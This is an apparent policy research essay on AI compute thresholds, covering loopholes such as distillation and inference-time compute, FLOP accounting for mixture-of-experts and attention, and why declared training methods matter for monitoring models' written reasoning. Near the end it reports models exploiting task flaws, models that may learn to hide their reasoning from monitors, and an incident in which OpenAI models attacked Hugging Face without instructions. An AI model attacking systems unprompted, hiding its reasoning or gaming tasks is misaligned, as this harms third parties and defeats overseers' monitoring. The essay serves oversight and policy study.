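Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁴ FLOP today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it will reach 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the original amount, after log 100 ÷ log r years.

| Yearly gain (r) | Where the figure comes from | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 5.7 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 |
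| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 1.7 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 |

These two amounts are the upper and lower thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty, so within one to six years, training that the treaty would ban today could take so little compute that it would need no approval.

The table assumes that research continues at its recent pace. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which should slow the erosion, and they would let the treaty's governing bodies change the thresholds. But they expect models trained at 10²⁴ FLOP to become more capable, perhaps much more, before any treaty takes effect.

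In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that a government can at first respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the limit for monitored data centres. Later, small clusters outside the monitoring system become large enough to train dangerous models. If a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and thinks that a halt of more than a few months would need some restrictions on research.

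### Four ways to gain capability below a threshold

General algorithmic progress lowers the compute that every developer needs. A developer can also choose techniques that keep a model under a legal limit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four such techniques and proposes a fix for each.

A developer could train a model to just below the compute threshold and then continue training it under the name of fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards the total once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive this figure from a scaling law in which 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest improvement one can detect with confidence. The rule would spare the many small firms that adapt existing models, but it would also miss some large gains in particular skills.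 The instruction examples that greatly improved OLMoE's school mathematics would come to only about 0.01% of its pre-training data, even at a thousand tokens each.

Reusing an existing model can reduce the compute needed to train a new one. Distillation is the best-known method. In "kickstarting", a new model learns a task from a trained model's demonstrations and may go on to surpass it, while "reincarnation" reuses earlier models to speed up reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can reduce compute by up to a factor of 10. For distillation, they infer this partly from how much smaller the new model can be than its teacher. In the experiment they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. The evidence for kickstarting is more direct, since it matched ordinary training in about a tenth of the steps in one experiment.

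A developer could train a large teacher above the threshold, keep it private, and release only a smaller model that falls below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating any model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or applying a threshold ten times lower to models that use these techniques. In the EU, the lower threshold would be 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵.

A developer can add untrained parameters to a trained model and continue training it. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. Reported reductions in training compute range from 20% to 76%, but most of the experiments used small models, so the reduction for a leading model is uncertain. The proposed fix is to set the compute threshold for expanded models at between a fifth and a half of the normal one.

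A model can use more compute after training by working longer on each request, or by trying many times and keeping the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can replace about 100 times more training compute. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding. They would convert the extra computation into an equivalent amount of training compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that then used 1,000 times the normal computation per request would count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

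Each correction requires a regulator to know more than a single FLOP figure. For fine-tuning, the regulator needs to know how the compute was split between the two phases. For reuse or expansion, it needs to know which earlier model the developer started from and how much compute that model took. Developers can answer these questions with brief facts. For example, a developer can state that it distilled its model from another without explaining how it chose the examples or set up the training.

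### Computing at the time of use

Later work gives more weight to what happens after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that capability is shifting from training to use in three ways. Models spend more computation on each request, developers connect them to tools and memory for long tasks, and compression lets capable models run on consumer hardware. None of these changes triggers a duty under the compute thresholds of the EU or the revoked American order. Like Heim and Koessler, Ansari would keep training thresholds only as a first screen.

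*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) helps to explain how far extra compute at inference can improve a model's answers. It distinguishes between extending one chain of reasoning and generating many separate answers to choose from. The theory reproduces the experimental finding that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 percentage points, the next 5 points need another tenfold increase. Generating many answers helps only if there is a good way to pick the right one, which probably explains why mathematics and coding benefit most.

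Cost limits this route for a company that serves millions of users, but it may not limit an attacker who needs to succeed only once. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Barnett notes that if dangerous results require very large amounts of computation when a model is used, they may be possible only in big data centres that inspectors already watch.

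A declaration of training methods can address only part of this. It could show that a developer used reinforcement learning to make a model reason at length, which suggests that the model will gain a lot from extra computation, but not how much computation a customer will spend on the model two years later. A regulator would need rules on use to cover that, and those rules are immature. Ansari reviewed 20 possible mechanisms and found that none would be adequate against a state determined to evade them.

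### From an incomplete measure to a duty to declare

The argument for declaring methods has four steps:

1. Regulators want to control what models can do, and they use compute as a stand-in.
2. Compute tracks capability only while methods stay the same.
3. Methods change quickly.
4. Developers must therefore declare their methods.

There is good evidence for the argument's premises, but the weakness of compute as a measure shows only that regulators need something more. Requiring developers to declare their methods would be justified only if it worked better than the alternatives, or at least added something to them.

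One alternative is to keep lowering the threshold. The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms, which doesn't require any developer to reveal its methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a proposal to raise the EU figure instead, to 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators would have to lower the threshold as methods improve if it is meant to prevent a fixed level of danger, but raise it as the largest runs grow if it is meant to pick out the leading models.

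For a halt, the threshold should therefore fall over time, but it is hard to know how fast. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 3 × 10²³ after a year if methods improve threefold, and to less than 2 × 10²² if they improve sixtyfold. Lowering it too slowly allows dangerous training runs, but lowering it too fast restricts a lot of harmless work, since Pistillo and Villalobos found fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2024, but hundreds of models above 10²³.

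Declarations could help regulators measure the rate of algorithmic progress more accurately. Ho and colleagues had to base their 2025 estimate on 12 Llama models because so few developers publish the data the calculation needs. They also had trouble telling which models had learned from others. A regulator that collected compute figures and test scores from every developer, and knew which models shared a training recipe and which were distilled, could repeat the calculation with many more model families. It would have to check the figures because, as Ansari points out, the existing threshold systems rely on developers' own reports. Since the rate is measured from past progress, it would not have helped anyone predict the transformer.

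A regulator needs fairly little data to estimate k and b. It needs to know that two models share a recipe, but not what the recipe is.

Another alternative is to test the finished model. This measures capability directly, however the developer achieved it, and is usually better for a law that controls release. Under a halt, it comes too late because the model already exists. Barnett points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, the size of an ordinary hard drive, so nobody could prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. Testing partly trained copies reduces the problem, but is possible only after the developer has begun the training run.

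Developers can declare their methods before any computation takes place, but it is less certain that the declaration would be useful, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capability from a list of its methods. Researchers who study published methods disagree about the yearly gain from algorithmic progress by a factor of more than 100. Ho and colleagues couldn't say why Llama 3.1 behaved differently from Llama 2, although Meta has published a good deal about both. If better data is the main source of progress, an account of the architecture would miss most of it. Small trial runs would only partly solve this problem. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage quadrupled between 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so a trial at the lower figure would have badly understated what the design could do.

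This objection is right about new methods but too strong for familiar ones. If an applicant proposes to reuse a known architecture and training method at a known size, the regulator can expect capabilities similar to those of earlier models in that family. If the applicant proposes a new architecture or a new kind of training, the regulator can't make that comparison, but it would know that its usual estimate is unreliable and could insist on a smaller run or more frequent tests. A short declaration would have revealed the two largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found. The type of architecture shows the switch to transformers, and the numbers of parameters and training tokens show the rebalancing between them.

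So the argument holds in a narrower form. The limits of compute as a measure justify asking developers for the total compute used across all phases of training, the compute behind any earlier model that the new one builds on, test scores for related models, and a statement of whether the methods are materially new. If the methods are new, regulators are also justified in asking for a description of them, because past experience is then a poor guide. The limits of compute don't justify collecting every developer's training code, because a regulator with the code still couldn't calculate what the model will be able to do. The regulator would need another reason to demand it, such as checking that the training run is the one the developer described.

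## What parameter counts, mixture-of-experts design and context length tell a regulator

A regulator that asks for the total compute of a training run needs a way to check the answer. Parameter counts, mixture-of-experts design and context length, together with the amount of training text, largely determine how many operations the run took. The regulator can then compare that figure with the number of chips used and the hours they ran. But each item is easy to misread, and some mistakes put the compute estimate on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

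### Parameters and the factor of six

The rule of thumb used earlier for OLMoE estimates training compute from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters each token uses and D is the number of training tokens. To make the prediction, a chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which accounts for two of the six operations. The correction takes two more calculations of the same size, one to trace the error back to the previous layer and one to work out how to change the parameter itself. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, time these three steps separately when they measure how fast their chips train.

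A parameter count alone doesn't determine training compute, because the number of training tokens, D, varies so much. In one worked example from the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. In another, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Only the smaller model exceeds the guidelines' threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

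D must also count repeated tokens, since developers often train on the same text more than once. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion were distinct. If a developer declared the size of such a data collection instead of the number of tokens processed, the formula would give a figure 42% too low.

### Active and total parameters

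For a mixture of experts, N means the active parameters, and in a large model the difference can decide which rules apply. DeepSeek (2024) trained V3, with its 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The compute is therefore about

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using the total parameters would give V3 a figure of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and far above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. The correct figure is a third of the threshold. The mistake is easy to make because the Commission's guidelines give the formula for dense models, where N is the total number of parameters, and none of their eight worked examples mentions experts. A developer may count the operations directly instead, but has to know that the simple formula doesn't apply.

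The error from using total parameters grows as designs become sparser. Each token uses 19% of OLMoE's parameters, 5.5% of V3's and 4.7% of Beam's, so using the total would make Beam's figure 21 times as large.

A developer that wanted to stay under a limit would have a reason to understate its active parameters. An inspector with the full configuration can check them. V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain experts. Each of those 58 layers has 256 experts that the router chooses among and one more that every token uses. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the parameters in each kind of layer. A layer with experts has about 11.5 billion, so 58 of them hold 667 billion, and the rest of the model brings the total to 671 billion. Each token passes through nine experts in each of these layers, with about 44 million parameters per expert. Those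 experts and the other parts that every token uses have 37.6 billion parameters in total. About 0.9 billion of these are in the table that converts tokens into numbers at the start, which involves a lookup but no multiplication. That leaves about 36.6 billion that matter for compute, which matches DeepSeek's rounded figure of 37 billion. An inspector could not do this calculation at level 2, which provides only a size range.

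Total parameters still affect how much memory a model needs. V3 takes up about 1,250 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, according to the same analysis. The active parameters largely determine how fast the model runs. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics chip, can run the complete V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second. A regulator worried about stolen or freely downloadable models would want both numbers, because a very large model can still run on cheap equipment if few of its parameters are active.

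Parameter counts do not distinguish a good design from a mediocre one of the same size. DeepSeek trained two models with 20.9 billion active parameters and 228.7 billion in total, on the same 578 billion tokens. They differed only in how training spread work evenly across the experts. The newer method raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5 and on a programming test from 40.2 to 46.3, although one general knowledge score fell slightly. The two models would look identical in a declaration of parameters, tokens and compute.

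### How much compute a sparse design saves

Mixture-of-experts designs weaken the link between compute and capability because they get more out of each operation. The saving was about twofold in the controlled experiments behind OLMoE, and comparisons between large models suggest a bigger one. According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, roughly a tenth of the 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. In DeepSeek's tests of the two models before post-training, V3 scored 61.6 against Llama's 49.0 on competition mathematics problems and 87.1 against 84.4 on a general knowledge test, while Llama was very slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

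But V3 was the newer model, and DeepSeek changed much more than the number of experts, so some of the tenfold saving must come from better data and other improvements in method. DeepSeek also ran the tests itself. The twofold figure is therefore a safer guide to the effect of sparsity alone, even though it comes from much smaller models.

Developers have a good way to separate these effects. Reflection AI trained a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters and fitted a curve relating prediction error to compute. For each proposed change, it then calculated how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new result, and divided this by the compute actually used. A ratio of 1.2 means the old recipe would have needed 20% more compute. The team treated changes of less than 5% as noise and learned little from models with under half a billion active parameters.

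A regulator could measure the value of a sparse design in the same way, but would need results from a comparable series of dense models. A regulator who knows only the number of experts can infer that the compute figure probably understates the model's capability relative to a dense model, but not by how much.

### Context length and the attention term

The formula 6 × N × D leaves out some of the computation in attention, the step in each layer that compares every token with the tokens before it and mixes in information from the relevant ones. This part multiplies tokens by each other, not by parameters, so the amount of computation depends on how much text the model takes in at once.

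For one pair of tokens, a layer needs about 4 × w operations, where w is the width of its attention, meaning the length of the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at this step. Half of the operations compare the two tokens and half do the mixing. Working out the correction takes twice as many again, for a total of 12 × w. If a model has L layers and each token looks at all n tokens in the sequence, attention adds 12 × L × n × w FLOP per token. Most language models look only backwards, a restriction called causal masking. An average token then has half the sequence behind it, so the extra term is

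6 × L × n × w FLOP per token.

In a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the parameters account for 420 billion FLOP per token. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 32 billion, or about 8%. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, it adds 515 billion, or about 120%, so the simple formula, which leaves out attention, would miss more than half of the compute.

A standard dense model with L layers and width w has roughly 12 × L × w² parameters, so at sequence length n, attention adds a share of about n ÷ 12w to the compute given by the simple formula. Attention can be safely ignored only if the width is much greater than a twelfth of the sequence length. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines sets a similar test but uses the number of parameters instead of the width. This appears to be a mistake, and it makes the test useless, because the 70-billion-parameter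 model passes by a factor of about six million at 131,072 tokens, even though the simple formula fails at that length.

V3 provides a check on the attention formula. DeepSeek pre-trained it on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Its attention has 128 parallel units, each using 192 numbers to compare tokens and 128 to mix them. This gives an average total width of 20,480, which is unusually large compared with the model's main width of 7,168. With the average width, the formula gives 31 billion FLOP per token for attention. Adding 220 billion for the 36.6 billion parameters gives just over 250 billion, which matches the figure from Zhao and colleagues. An inspector who used the main width instead would get only 11 billion for attention.

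#### Three ways to misread a context length

The context length a developer advertises may differ greatly from the length it trained on. V3 accepts 128,000 tokens, but DeepSeek added that ability at the end, with 1,000 training steps at about 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 at about 128,000. If an inspector assumed the full length for the whole run, the formulas would give 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is nearly five times too high and would wrongly put V3 above the EU threshold. Reflection AI pre-trained Beam on sequences of 16,384 tokens, later raised the length to 512,000, and found that the model could handle a million.

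Leaving out attention can produce the opposite error. V3's extension used only about 126 billion tokens, and the simple formula puts its compute at 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. With attention included, the figure is about 1.05 × 10²³. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP, so a developer extending an existing model in this way would be well within the limit under the simple formula and slightly over it with attention included. The recorded chip time is more consistent with the higher figure, because the extension took 119,000 chip-hours, about 4.5% of the time spent on pre-training, for less than 1% as many tokens.

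Some models don't use full attention. In five out of six of Beam's layers, a token attends to only the nearest 512 tokens. The training program also blocked attention between documents packed into the same sequence. The attention formula would add 22% to the compute from Beam's parameters, but Reflection AI puts attention at about 2% of the total. An inspector therefore needs to know the attention pattern as well as the context length.

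Context length gives some idea of what a model is for, since a model that can take in a million tokens can work through a large body of code or a long series of actions. But V3's extension shows that a developer can add this ability cheaply later. Limiting an exempted run to a short context would therefore restrict the developer only as long as somebody checked what it did with the model after the run.

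### Comparing the design with the chips

The hardware estimate introduced earlier can be written as

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training operations. Chips lose much of the rest while they wait for data from memory or from each other.

DeepSeek reports 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, of which 2.664 million went into pre-training. An H800 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format. At that speed, the chips could have done 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the full 2.788 million hours. The simple estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore implies that they ran at about a third of their peak. The table uses only the pre-training hours and shows how the result depends on what one counts and which peak speed one uses.

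| What the count includes | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 17% |
| Parameters and causal attention | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 39% | 20% |
| Parameters and full attention | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 44% | 22% |

The second row agrees very closely with the 38.94% of the 16-bit peak that Zhao and colleagues measured while the chips were running. They give 43.73% for the same run if they count attention in both directions. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that DeepSeek's figures for parameters, tokens and chip-hours belong to the same run.

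Number format matters because an H800 chip can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the training run. The Commission counts operations equally in either format. An inspector who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 16-bit numbers would conclude that the run could not have exceeded the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, even at full speed. With 8-bit numbers, the maximum is 2 × 10²⁵, so the chip-hours alone can't rule out that the run crossed the threshold.

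#### A check that doesn't close

Beam is a harder case because its design and its hardware use give different estimates of training compute. The design implies 6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same as V3's. Reflection AI pre-trained it on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days, and reports a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations a second per chip and an average utilisation of 18%. Multiplying these gives 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 40% more than the design implies.

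Part of the gap probably comes from lost time. The 18% is an average over training steps that the chips carried out, so it omits the time when the run was stopped after a fault. It may also include steps that the team had to repeat. The company says 92.3% of the time was productive towards the end of the run. To explain the gap completely, the productive share would have to average about 70% over the whole run. A regulator would need to ask for a log of interruptions before drawing any conclusion.

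The two runs also show that guessing the utilisation is risky. V3's chips averaged 39% of their 16-bit peak during pre-training, while dividing Beam's design-based figure by the full chip time gives about 13%. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%, which for Beam would give 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold and about four times the design-based figure.

A developer could cheat within this range. If DeepSeek had declared half its real number of tokens, its chips would have appeared to run at about 20% of their peak, still better than Beam's. Comparing design with chip-hours therefore exposes a tenfold understatement but can miss a twofold one.

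Timing the training steps would make the check much stricter. V3's training processed about 63 million tokens per step, and Zhao and colleagues timed a step at 19.9 seconds on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which agrees with the declared chip-hours. An inspector could time a few steps and use the length of the run to work out the number of tokens, without reading any of the text. The inspector would still have to confirm that the chips kept doing the same work for the rest of the run, for instance by re-running parts of it later.

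### Deciding which operations count

Two developers could use the same formulas and still declare different totals because they disagree about where a training run begins and ends. The Commission's guidelines give the most detailed official answer. Under them, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities counts towards the systemic-risk threshold, with some exceptions. Developers may use either the design or the hardware method, and their estimates must be accurate to within 30%. Requiring both methods would add little work and would give the AI Office a check it otherwise lacks.

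Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a stricter standard that counts everything a developer spends on a project. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for letting developers leave out abandoned versions of a model and repeated calculations.

| Activity | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
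|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data, including samples the developer throws away | Count | Count |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Count |
| Training an existing open model that the developer builds on | Count | Leave out, unless the same developer released it recently |
| Versions of the model that the developer abandons | Leave out if they yield only lessons for the staff | Count |
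| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Count |
| Safety tests | Leave out | Leave out if they don't make the model more capable |

The teacher model is the most important difference, and Casper and colleagues use V3 as their example. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, but that leaves out the cost of training R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek used a version of to generate examples for V3's post-training. DeepSeek did state that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The Commission's rules would count the computation used to generate those examples but not the far larger computation used to train R1.

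Counting R1's compute towards V3's total wouldn't change V3's status in the EU. Scher and colleagues put the compute for R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and adding all of it to V3's own would still give less than the 10²⁵ threshold. A larger teacher could push the total over the threshold, and the Commission's exception would then leave open the distillation loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. On this point, the stricter rule is better for a halt.

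The stricter rule also has practical problems. Research is rarely confined to one model, so a developer has to decide how much of a shared experiment to attribute to each, and Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear. They propose that the developer justify every estimate and exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check. They also want a separate threshold for cost. A developer could reduce its compute by paying people to write training data instead of generating it, but the payments would appear in its accounts.

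Their exemption for open models fits domestic law better than a halt. They argue that anyone can already obtain these models, so the new developer's contribution is what matters. But a body verifying a halt would care how capable the resulting model is, and a little further training on a strong open model could produce a more capable model than training from scratch with the permitted compute.

#### Reinforcement learning

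Reinforcement learning is now the largest difficulty. Post-training took 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. Two years later, Reflection AI used about 10,500 chips for four weeks on reinforcement learning for Beam, more than twice the chip time of the model's pre-training.

The factor of six doesn't fit this work. For each chip that updated Beam's parameters, between four and five others were generating attempts at tasks for the model to learn from. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and each token the developer then trains on takes another six. The regulator would need to know how many tokens were generated, how many were trained on, and how long the attempts were, since attention adds a lot of compute in long ones.

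The hardware method gives only a wide range. At full speed, the 10,500 chips could have done 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four weeks. If they averaged 12% of that, pre-training and reinforcement learning together would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. They may well have averaged much less, because chips generating text one token at a time mostly wait for data from memory. Beam's parameter count and its 23.8 trillion training tokens are enough to estimate pre-training compute well, but not enough to determine whether the finished model exceeds the EU threshold.

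### Which items a compute check needs

To check the figure for pre-training, a regulator needs a handful of numbers for each phase:

- the active parameters and the number of tokens processed, including repeats;
- the length of the sequences used in training, which may be much shorter than the advertised context length;
- the type and number of chips, the hours they worked, and the number format;
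- the tokens in each training step, the time per step, and the time lost to interruptions.

This is a level 2 declaration with a few exact numbers added. None of these numbers describes what the data contain or how the developer chose the data. The total parameter count isn't needed for the calculation, but it helps in judging what equipment could run the model.

The EU's documentation form asks for a model's total parameters but not its active parameters, which are more useful for checking the declared compute. If the AI Office derives the active parameters from the declared compute, it can't use them to check that figure. The form's sample-task entry offers a partly independent check, but asking for the active parameters would be simpler.

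Level 3 is necessary in two situations. If a developer trains on long sequences, the regulator needs the number of layers, the attention width and the share of layers that attend to the whole sequence. If the regulator doubts the declared number of active parameters, it needs the full configuration to count them layer by layer.

To check the compute used for reinforcement learning, a regulator needs some information from level 4: how many tokens the model generated, how many the developer trained on, and whether other models produced or scored them. The developer can disclose this without revealing the tasks it set or how it rewarded the answers. Training code would make the calculation more precise, but the check doesn't require it.

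## What a declaration of training methods tells a regulator

A regulator can check the compute of most training runs without learning how the developer chose its data, which behaviour it rewarded, or which other models the new model learned from. It might ask about these methods to forecast what the finished model will be able to do, or to enforce rules about how developers may build models. A declaration of methods is poor evidence for a forecast, but the regulator needs one to enforce some rules.

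### Forecasting and enforcement

A list of training methods helps a regulator predict what a model will be able to do mainly when the developer is reusing a familiar combination of methods. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training based on the resulting model's capabilities, but they propose limiting compute instead because no one can confidently predict those capabilities in advance.

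To enforce a rule about training methods, a regulator only has to compare what the developer did with what the rule allows. It doesn't have to know how capable the model will be. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of misconduct. Suppose a treaty forbids developers to reward a model for how its written reasoning looks. Two training runs could have the same compute, parameters and number of tokens, and differ only in whether the program that assigns rewards reads the reasoning. Compute figures couldn't show which run breaks the rule.

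*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, lists rules that the United States and China might agree on. They include keeping models' reasoning readable, not building frontier models that reason in "neuralese" (internal numbers that people can't read), approving every model before use, and banning certain uses. Cankaya argues that a model's total training FLOP provides little information about whether any of these rules are being followed, and would instead collect evidence about each piece of work the chips carry out.

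Declaring training methods can therefore help enforcement in a way that compute figures cannot, but only where there are rules about methods. None of the laws described earlier forbids a training method, so the argument applies mainly to a halt, where states could write such rules into the conditions for exempting a training run.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and number format

Reinforcement learning's share of a training run's chip time ranges from a tiny fraction for V3 to most of it for Beam. A large share suggests that a model will reason at length, but doesn't indicate how good it will be at any particular task.

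A regulator should treat a large share of reinforcement learning in a model's training as a reason to ask what the developer rewarded and to test the model's reasoning, but not as a breach in itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier models stayed close to human language because nearly all their training relied on text that people had written or judged. Training in which a program rewards only correct results lacks that influence, and earlier research suggests that it can make models drift away from legible English. The evidence from large models is more reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for leading models did not appear to make their reasoning much harder to monitor, and that models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor.

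If a developer distils its model (the student) from another (the teacher), knowing which teacher it used helps the regulator predict the student's abilities unusually well, because the student will often come close to the teacher on the tasks it copied. The regulator can also apply rules about the teacher to the student, including rules on compute thresholds or readable reasoning. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that developers flag any use of teachers that do a lot of reasoning in internal numbers, because a student with an ordinary design might inherit some of the dangers.

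A change of number format matters a great deal for counting the operations in a training run, though it reveals almost nothing about what the model can do or how it reasons. Suppose a developer plans a 60-day run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP with 16-bit numbers and switches halfway through to 8-bit numbers, which its chips process about twice as fast. By day 60, the chips could have done 50% more operations than planned, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft treaty would count all of them, so the run would exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP even though the developer had used the declared chips for the declared time. The draft would also let the verifying body restrict which number formats chips can use, to help distinguish AI work from other computing.

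### Why readable reasoning depends on methods

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working on a problem. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, probably around 100 in leading models according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. If a problem needs more steps than the stack provides, the model writes an intermediate result, reads it back at the first layer and continues.

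Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that models' written reasoning gives safety researchers a rare opportunity. In a transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written text. For a hard enough task, the model therefore has to use the text as working memory, and people can usually understand it because the model first learned from human language. On easier tasks, models don't have to write out their reasoning but often do. Developers can use a second program to read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. When models have exploited flaws in their tasks, their written reasoning has often described doing so.

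A model's reasoning is also useful after an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*).

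This evidence has limits. Some harmful acts may need little reasoning, and a model can write harmless text while other relevant reasoning stays internal. More advanced models may learn to hide their reasoning deliberately. Korbak and colleagues accept these limits and say monitoring should add to other safety measures, not replace them. But techniques for reading a model's internal numbers directly are still immature, so a regulator that lost the written reasoning would have little to replace it with.

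A declaration of compute leaves out choices that influence whether a model's written reasoning stays readable. The most important are the model's design and how training rewards affect that reasoning.

### Designs that reason in internal numbers

An ordinary transformer passes each token through its stack of layers once. A looped transformer passes each token through some or all of its layers several times before it writes anything, so it can do more reasoning without producing text. Raschka's *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs the same 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model with only the parameters of a 22-layer one.

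Looping also makes the compute formula give too low a figure. The factor of six is correct only if each token uses each parameter once. If the "3B" in the model's name means 3 billion parameters, the formula gives 5 × 10²³ FLOP for its 28 trillion training tokens. Running the layers twice nearly doubles this, to just under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. An inspector who knew the parameter count but not about the loop would calculate about half the true figure.

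A looped design is easy to identify but hard to base a forecast on. Kahn reports that looped models in some studies matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), a forum post, gives a much more modest estimate, that running a block of layers twice was equivalent to having about 38% more parameters.

#### The case of GPT-6 Astra

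The public learned about the most important looped model from the press, when The Information reported in early September 2026 that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Other experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might go further.

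Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the calculations in its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4. This is reassuring if correct, because a model of that depth should still need to write out its reasoning on complex tasks. But the statement would have serious gaps as a declaration. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders don't know the depth used for comparison. A factor of two may also matter more than it appears to. The forum post cites an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing anything. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The post expresses little confidence in the exact figure and says looping is expected to help less than extra layers do.

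Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI may have set the number of loops low and might easily be able to raise it. Researchers have done this with an experimental model called Huginn, which was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards. But more loops are not always better, and the largest looped model in the published research uses only two.

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an outside test in which models had to follow a number through a series of small sums without writing any reasoning. Measured by the length at which a model succeeded half the time, Astra handled series about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next best model on the test, and seven times as long as GPT-4. As the test's author says, the result doesn't prove anything about Astra's design, and nobody appears to have confirmed it. A regulator that was told how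 many layers and loops a model has would not need to guess from such tests.

#### A measure that works before training

Redwood Research proposes a way to turn this concern into a number. Its measure counts the longest chain of calculations a system can perform without passing through readable text. For a standard transformer with L layers, a width of w and a context of n tokens, this is roughly

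depth = L × (4 log₂ w + log₂ n + 17),

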